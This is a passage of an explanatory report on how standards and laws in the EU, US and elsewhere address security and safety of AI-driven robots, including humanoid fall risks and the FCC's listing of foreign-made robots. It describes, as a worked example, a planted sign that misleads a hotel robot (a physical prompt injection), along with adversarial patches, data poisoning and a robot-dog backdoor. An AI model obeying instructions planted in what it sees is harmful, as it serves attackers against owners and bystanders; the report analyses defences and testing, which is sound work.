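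Suppose a humanoid robot is carrying a suitcase to a hotel lift when it sees a sign that says to use the back stairs, and does so. If a prankster wrote the sign to fool the robot, an attacker instructed the action. If decorators left the sign for guests and the robot mistook it for an order, nobody instructed the robot, and its walk to the stairs could be a control incident. Once the sign is gone, the hotel may be unable to tell which happened.

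The distinction exists because responders look for an intruder when a system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but for a fault in an AI system's behaviour when that system is the source of a control incident. NIST also plans to cover attacks elsewhere. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a new version of its main incident response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. NIST has set no deadlines.

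The TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the definition for leaving out prompt injection and backdoors. He also objects that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and credentials through which an agent acts. The list also omits the motors through which a robot acts.

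### Household devices and factory controls

Several of Unitree's flaws would have violated a much older ETSI standard, EN 303 645, which sets basic security requirements for internet-connected consumer devices. It requires each device to have its own keys to protect its communications, but the robots affected by UniPwn all shared a single key. The standard also requires software to validate input from user interfaces and networks, which Unitree's Wi-Fi setup failed to do.

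EN 303 645 also requires makers to document a device's external sensors, such as cameras and microphones, in a way that users can understand. This helps people find out what a robot or a pair of glasses can record. The standard does little about misleading signs, because its rule on input doesn't clearly cover what a camera sees, and a sign in plain English would pass most checks for malformed data.

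Factories use a different series, IEC 62443. The owner divides a plant into zones, restricts the connections between them and chooses a security level for each zone based on how capable an attacker it must resist. A robot's internal network could be its own zone, which would make it harder for outsiders to publish forged movement commands. The series also contains a rule on validating input that affects the control system, but engineers wrote it for values such as temperatures and set points. A system can easily reject a temperature of 4,000 degrees as out of range, but it has no comparable range for checking an instruction such as "use the back stairs".

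Governments have published broader advice on AI in operational technology, the systems that run pumps, production lines and other physical processes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* includes human oversight and continuous testing of models. SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT* adds that operators should understand how a manipulated model could affect physical processes and people's safety. In May 2026, five countries issued guidance on AI agents in critical infrastructure and defence. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that this guidance recommends introducing agents gradually.

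NIST is also revising its guide to operational technology. The draft is dated 21 September 2026 and comments are due by 30 November, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*.

### Which robots do the safety standards cover?

Robot safety standards depend heavily on where the robot works and how it moves. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), part of ISO 10218, covers industrial robots. OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards* calls the new edition the first major revision since 2011 and notes that it adds cybersecurity requirements.

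It is less clear whether a humanoid counts as an industrial robot. In a reader's comment on The Robot Report, Akshay Chalana interprets the new edition of ISO 10218 as covering a humanoid's arms in a factory but not the hazards created when it moves around. ISO also says in its proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility.

The proposal also described gaps in related standards. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, and another ISO project, on industrial mobile robots in general, both exclude robots that balance. ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in industry. A humanoid walking through a factory therefore had no dedicated ISO safety standard.

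The new project, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. Franklin says the industry couldn't easily agree on what a humanoid is because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. Defining the robots by what happens when they lose power avoids that disagreement and also includes robot dogs.

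ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. It had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, and the group aims to publish it around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a planned European standard too.

ISO 25785-1 will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover many of the humanoids shipped recently, because parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in shipments. The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls. A humanoid steered by remote control could therefore be exempt, even though it would fall with the same force.

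Humanoids in hotels and shops come closer to the scope of ISO 13482. A new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was at the final draft stage in June 2026 and will replace the 2014 edition. It covers personal and commercial robots and accounts for physical contact between robots and people. DIN's *Robotics* (2024) describes it as the counterpart of ISO 10218 for non-industrial settings.

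China is developing its own standards. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a framework for humanoid and embodied AI standards, with safety and ethics as one of six parts. The framework is only a plan, so what a Chinese manufacturer has to test will depend on the individual standards that follow.

### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid fall

A four-wheeled robot stays upright when its power fails because its weight rests between its wheels. A humanoid stands on two small feet, and its motors constantly correct small leans. While it walks, its weight is sometimes beyond the foot on the ground, and only the next step keeps it from falling.

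A simple model shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a stiff pole that pivots at the ankles, with all its mass at height h. Without power, a small lean θ₀ grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². With the mass at 0.7 m and an initial lean of 2 degrees, the robot passes 30 degrees after about 0.9 seconds. A real humanoid would also bend at the knees and hips, so the figure is only a rough guide. Someone standing next to a 41 kg robot would still have very little time to move.

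The usual rules for emergency stops assume that a machine without power is safe. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once (category 0), stopping under control and then cutting the power (category 1), and stopping under control with the power left on (category 2). An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The stop that Siemens tested left the G1 standing under power, which resembles category 2. A humanoid could meet category 1 by kneeling or sitting down before its power goes off, but that takes longer, and its balance software has to work the whole time.

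IEC 62443 has the same problem. It requires a control system to be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. The suggested states are no power, the last good value or a fixed value. Without power, a walking humanoid falls. If its joints hold their last positions in mid-step, it may topple, and a fixed pose is safe only if the robot can reach it without losing its balance.

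A humanoid can't stop safely without its balance software, so protecting that software from attackers is part of protecting people from injury. Security and safety have usually had separate standards and separate engineers.

Security measures can interfere with a safe stop. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* (2026) describes research at George Mason University on security controls that created physical hazards. Limits on login attempts locked operators out of building controls during emergencies, and electronic door latches that failed in fires trapped people inside. In other systems, setting up an encrypted connection took longer than the 100 milliseconds available to a safety loop.

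A robot's maker could easily repeat such mistakes. Locking out a humanoid's operator after several wrong passwords protects well against guessing, but it may also prevent the operator from stopping the robot. Automatic shutdown, one of the practices that NIST and its partners recommend, is sensible for a software agent, but if the agent controls a walking robot, the shutdown has to leave the balance software running.

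The George Mason team also examined 292 US policy documents on critical infrastructure, issued between 2000 and 2025. For systems that control physical processes, it found eight obligations concerning recovery, seven of which were to notify the government of a failure. The policies did not require equipment to be able to reach a safe state by itself. EN 304 223 recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, but as part of disaster recovery, which takes far longer than a robot takes to fall.

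### Would anyone have to test the hotel robot?

The hotel robot followed a sign to the back stairs. A useful test for this kind of failure would put misleading signs in a robot's view while it did its normal work, and count how often it left its task or did something dangerous. The table shows how close each document comes to requiring such a test.

| Document | Status | Does it apply to the hotel robot? | Closest provision |
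| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025 | Yes | Withstand adversarial attacks; security testing before release and before use |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Yes, as guidance | Secure AI systems against adversarial inputs |
| October 2026 practices | Published, voluntary | Perhaps, since the hotel deploys an agent | Test controls and monitors; a malicious sign is outside the main definition |
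| AI 100-2, ATLAS and the OWASP list | Published | Yes, as catalogues | Names for the attack, with no pass mark |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Published | Only if the robot is a consumer device | Validate input from user interfaces and networks |
| IEC 62443 | Published | Not directly, because it is for industry | Validate input that affects control |
| ISO 10218 | Published 2025 | No, because a hotel isn't an industrial site | None for this robot |
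| ISO 13482 | New edition at final draft in June 2026 | Yes | Safety requirements for contact with people |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | No, because the public is present | None for this robot |

EN 304 223 comes closest to requiring tests with malicious signs. It requires the robot to withstand crafted inputs, which include such signs, and clause 5.2.5-1 requires security testing before release. A developer who takes those clauses seriously would include malicious signs when testing a robot that has a camera, but an auditor couldn't cite a sentence that a developer violated by leaving them out.

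The standard also requires the hotel, as the system's operator, to test the robot before putting it to work, with the developer's support. Few hotels would know how to compute a sign that misleads the robot for this test, and the standard recommends hiring independent testers but does not require it.

ISO 13482 might protect the guests without any test involving signs. If a safety engineer makes sure that the robot can't fall down a staircase, that protection works whatever sent the robot there. Standards that start from hazards therefore don't require anyone to foresee every trick. But they don't prevent attacks in which each movement is physically harmless. For example, the sign could send the robot to a side door, where it safely hands the suitcase to a waiting thief.

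### Adapt the old standards or write new ones?

The sign attack is a good argument for adapting existing standards, because the same sign could mislead machines that a standard for humanoids would leave out, such as wheeled delivery robots, drones and camera glasses. ETSI could add tests with cameras to its compliance guidance, so that every maker that follows EN 304 223 would know what to test. Megas and colleagues explain that NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to single AI agents and groups of agents.

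Adapting a standard requires more than citing an old one, though. In the policy documents that the George Mason researchers studied, 87% of the obligations to withstand an attack relied on external technical standards. Of those references, 61% were to general IT catalogues, which cover matters such as logging and passwords but not the analysis of physical hazards. A robot could meet the requirements of such a catalogue and still follow instructions written on any sign it sees.

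Humanoids' need to balance is a better argument for new standards. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. If a standard treats loss of power as safe, adding a paragraph about falling wouldn't be enough, because a humanoid can fall when it loses power.

The last revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to OEM Magazine, while the group writing ISO 25785-1, a new standard, has given itself three. Franklin calls that fast for standards work, and the schedule may slip. Even if it doesn't, the makers of today's humanoids will have sold several generations of robots by 2028.

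The two problems probably need different solutions. Falls need the new ISO standard and an equivalent for places open to the public. For signs, the existing AI security standards need to include a specific test.

Such a test would need 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot obeys fewer than one malicious sign in 100, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. At five minutes a trial, that is about 25 hours of walking. The tester would also have to change the signs regularly, or developers could train their models to ignore the familiar ones. EN 304 223 recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again, so a maker that often replaces its model might have to run most of the trials in simulation and repeat a sample of them on the real robot.

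Who tests for compliance also matters. Help Net Security cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of US defence contractors claimed to comply with a NIST security standard, but only 30% had passed a verified assessment.

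## What do laws and import rules require?

The European Union has set legal security requirements for nearly every connected product sold there, wherever it was made. The United States has instead barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots, however secure they are, unless the government grants an exemption.

### Security duties for every connected product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) imposes the broadest duties. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* gives baby monitors and smartwatches as examples. Humanoids, AI glasses and internet-connected cameras also fit the definition.

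The Act requires makers to sell products without known exploitable flaws, keep out unauthorised users, protect stored and transmitted data, collect no more data than the product needs, and fix flaws during a support period. These duties also cover the maker's cloud service if the product needs it for one of its functions. The maker of a vacuum cleaner with secure firmware could therefore still break the law if its cloud service let strangers steer the machine.

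Most makers may assess their own products, and this probably includes makers of humanoids and AI glasses. Home security cameras are on a list of "important" products, whose makers must either follow a recognised standard or bring in an outside assessor.

The main duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027. Products that reach the market earlier are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. European law applies this test to each unit rather than each model, so a G1 that Unitree supplies in November 2027 would be exempt, while an identical one supplied in January 2028 would have to comply.

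### What makers must already report

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. This requirement also applies to products sold before that date.

Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a robot maker that becomes reasonably certain attackers are using a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the full notification. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the maker must also tell affected users.

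Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a flaw triggers these deadlines only if there is reliable evidence that someone exploited it without the system owner's permission. Unitree would therefore not have to report UniBLEed just because Laflamme, a researcher, had taken over robots he was allowed to test. The strangers who shouted abuse through Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 had no such permission, so a similar attack today on a product sold in the EU would probably require a report.

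According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a maker that stops supporting a product no longer has to fix its flaws but still has reporting duties. The maker of an unsupported street camera might therefore have to report that attackers were using a flaw in it, which could prompt a city to replace the camera.

The reporting rules fit less well when a stranger plants a sign to give a robot instructions. An incident is severe if it can harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions, and a robot obeying such a sign might qualify. But the maker can report only incidents it learns about, and a planted sign may leave no trace.

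### Laws for radios, machines and AI

Since August 2025, security rules under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive have required internet-connected radio devices to avoid harming networks. Devices that handle personal data must also protect it. These rules generally cover robots, glasses and cameras that use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

The 2023 Machinery Regulation concerns physical danger, so it matters for a humanoid but not for glasses or an ordinary camera. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Makers must also protect safety-critical software against corruption, which would include an attacker switching off a robot's collision detection.

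Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to covering attacks on models. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, including by poisoning training data or using inputs designed to cause mistakes. An adversarial patch is clearly such an input, and a misleading sign arguably is too. But a product isn't high-risk merely because it contains an AI model, so the article doesn't automatically protect someone wearing AI glasses.

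The UK's law on connected consumer products, in force since April 2024, is much narrower. It bans universal default passwords and requires makers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. The Bluetooth key that Unitree's robots shared caused the same kind of problem as a universal password, but the ban doesn't clearly cover encryption keys.

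### Which robots has the United States excluded?

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission, or FCC (2026), added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. A group of agencies convened by the White House made the security judgement and sent it on 27 July to the FCC, which was legally required to act on it.

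Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* reproduces the definition. A robot is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is a mechanical device that can move or navigate on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, following commands or responding to sensor data.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation.

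The definition covers software whether it runs on the robot or elsewhere, and explicitly includes AI model weights. It excludes connected cars, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices such as surgical robots and wheelchairs, and fixed industrial arms. The Universal Robots factory arms with the severe flaw would therefore usually be excluded, but the same arm on a motorised base could be covered.

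Some of the other machines that feed AI agents appear elsewhere on the Covered List.

| Product | EU Cyber Resilience Act | US robot listing | Other US listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid | Covered | Covered if foreign-produced | None for humanoids as a group |
| Robot vacuum over 4.4 pounds with its dock | Covered | Covered if foreign-produced | None for vacuums as a group |
| AI glasses | Covered | Not covered, because they can't move themselves | None for glasses as a group |
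| Internet-connected camera | Covered | Not covered if fixed | Hikvision and Dahua cameras for certain security uses, since 2021 |
| Wi-Fi router | Covered | Not covered | Foreign-produced consumer routers, since March 2026 |

"Foreign-produced" also has a technical meaning, which Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains. A robot counts as domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% for robots delivered from 2029.

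Suppose a company builds a humanoid in Ohio from parts costing $10,000, of which $7,000 worth are American. At 70%, the robot counts as domestic until the end of 2028 and as foreign after that. It doesn't matter whether the remaining parts come from China or Germany, or where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software.

### Robots already on sale

The listing applies only to new models. Owners can keep using their robots, and shops can keep importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised. According to the FCC (2026) fact sheet, the listing also doesn't affect purchases or use by the federal government. This is a strange gap in a national security measure, although other laws may restrict what agencies buy.

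The listing would also have blocked security fixes if the FCC had not issued a waiver the same day. Under a rule that took effect in December 2025, makers can't use the normal procedure for modifying an authorised device once it is on the Covered List, even for a software patch. According to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), the waiver allows already authorised robots to receive, until at least 1 January 2029, software and firmware updates that protect consumers.

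The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes, so a maker could not use it to replace an insecure chip in an existing model. If the FCC lets it expire, the robots already in people's homes will have no clear legal route to new patches. Consumer Reports' *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers* notes that the government has already extended a similar deadline for routers.

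### How can a foreign-made robot get an exemption?

A maker can apply for a Conditional Approval, which only the Department of War (the Pentagon) can grant for robots. Applications close on 1 January 2028. The maker must disclose its ownership, suppliers and components, say where the robot's design and software come from, and submit a plan for moving production to the United States. Sidley reports that the plan must state how many people the company will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest.

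Justin Stewart of Consumer Reports objects that the application contains no questions about encryption, authentication or what happens to customers' data when they sell their robots. The department may still look into these matters, since the law firm Steptoe quotes it as planning to assess national security risks along with supply chains and manufacturing commitments. The approval for Matic's floor-cleaning robot also depends on updated product vetting, according to ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval*. Even so, a buyer can infer little from an approval about whether the robot would withstand an attack like UniBLEed.

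Matic, a Californian company, told Consumer Reports that it assembles its robots in the United States, but it presumably needed an exemption because too many of its parts were foreign. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) reports that seven robot makers had received approvals by 26 October. They included Sweden's Husqvarna and South Korea's T-Robotics, but no Chinese company. Some approvals covered a whole family of products, so the department had not necessarily examined every model.

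Four days later, the FCC announced exemptions for nine more devices, some of them drones and power inverters. According to National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters*, a company can lose its exemption if it doesn't follow its plan for American production.

### What security evidence did the government cite?

The determination cites three sets of flaws, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*. The first gave remote access to thousands of household robots in early 2026. FindLaw identifies it as the DJI Romo case. The second could have let one hijacked humanoid find and attack others nearby, which matches UniPwn. The third was the apparent backdoor in a Chinese robot dog, reported in April 2025.

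All three are real flaws, but some accounts exaggerate the first. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* describes someone accessing as many as 7,000 robots in American homes. The determination, as quoted by Deseret News (2026), refers to "homes around the world", which fits the 24 countries in Azdoufal's case.

The government also points out that some countries forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws, which could give those countries' governments time to exploit them. Such bans are a better reason than the three flaws to treat a robot's origin as a security matter, because a programmer in any country can forget to check who owns a vacuum.

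### The case for the ban

The strongest argument for excluding a maker is that no test of its robot can establish what the robot will do after the next update. A humanoid might pass every test in June and receive new software in July that sends camera images abroad or disables its motors. If a government could order the maker to send that update, good encryption would protect the update in transit but wouldn't stop the robot from installing it.

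Robotics adviser Robert Little, quoted in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), makes a related argument against banning companies one by one, which is that the risk comes from the Chinese government's authority over every company that operates in China. There is no public evidence that it has used this authority to exploit a commercial robot, but another government could reasonably want protection before that happens.

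The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that it is easier to act before foreign robots become as embedded in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment became in communications networks. Acting that early is still plausible for humanoids because they are rare. It is too late for robot vacuums, because Chinese companies already dominate that market.

Dependence on suppliers is a danger separate from hacking. China refines over 90% of the world's magnet rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets, according to Georg Stieler, another adviser quoted by Demaitre. Robot motors need these magnets, so an export ban could stop American factories from building or repairing robots. The 65% rule only partly addresses this, because a magnet may account for a tiny share of a robot's cost and still be impossible to replace.

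The definition of "foreign-produced" is also a poor fit for the argument about updates. The listing would not cover a robot built in Ohio from American parts, even if a Chinese company wrote and updated its software, while a robot built in Germany with software from Boston would need an exemption. The US Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, which Sidley compares with the listing, is instead based on links to China or Russia and covers software as well as hardware. A similar rule for robots would match the stated threat more closely.

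### The case against it

Domestic robots can have the same flaws. An American company makes the Vision 60, whose control page had no login. If the robot's parts meet the cost threshold, the listing does not cover it and gives its maker no reason to add a login. The listing also does not remove vulnerable foreign models already in use, and Unitree can keep selling any model the FCC authorised before 28 July.

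Stieler expects the ban to cut American start-ups and laboratories off from future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. This would also affect security research, much of which relies on Unitree's cheaper robots. Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis says the ban may also hurt American companies that planned to build robots abroad. He expects little immediate effect on Chinese humanoid makers, most of which had not entered the US market.

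Many of the people judging the ban stand to gain or lose from it. Evan Beard, who called the ban one of the strongest technology-security actions in modern US history, runs the American robot maker Standard Bots. The Consumer Technology Association, which wants a more targeted policy, represents companies that sell imported devices.

Nobody has yet measured how the listing has affected robot sales or security, and the nearest evidence concerns drones. Stieler notes that after years of restrictions on Chinese drones, the United States still has no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones, and that the American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023. He accepts that restrictions can reduce security risks, but says they don't create a competitive domestic industry by themselves.

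China's Ministry of Commerce demanded on 30 July that the United States revoke the listing and threatened countermeasures. The ministry said the measure was discriminatory in substance although the US presented it as neutral, according to Global Times' *China will take resolute countermeasures if US insists on robot, inverter bans*. Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026) also reports the charge that the US had overstretched the concept of national security.

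The wording is neutral, since it also covers Swedish and South Korean robots. The early approvals went to companies from those countries and not to Chinese ones. That is consistent with the ministry's complaint, but a list of approvals leaves out companies that applied and were refused. Trade policy has since become more closely tied to the ban. Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) reports that on 28 October President Trump ordered negotiations over robot imports and said he might impose tariffs depending on the outcome.

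### Which rule would have prevented the vacuum flaws?

DJI's cloud let Azdoufal reach other customers' vacuums. If the US listing had come before DJI applied to sell the Romo in the United States, DJI would have needed an exemption to sell it there. Without one, no American buyer would have been exposed, but the listing would not have protected homes in other countries. The exemption application would not have required DJI to answer questions about cloud permissions.

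Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the same flaw would breach the duty to keep out unauthorised users. But DJI would probably have done its own assessment of the vacuum, and a company that overlooked the flaw while designing its cloud could overlook it again in the assessment. The duty would work better if regulators ran their own tests. Tokay0 needed only two vacuums to demonstrate the similar Shark flaw, so a regulator would need little more than that and some expert time.

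The Shark case is harder for the American approach to address. SharkNinja is an American company, and its flaw may have exposed far more vacuums than DJI's did. The listing would cover a new Shark model built abroad, but SharkNinja could avoid it by moving production to the United States and using enough American parts, even if the new vacuums connected to the same cloud with the same excessive permissions. In Europe, the company would have to fix those permissions wherever it built the vacuums.
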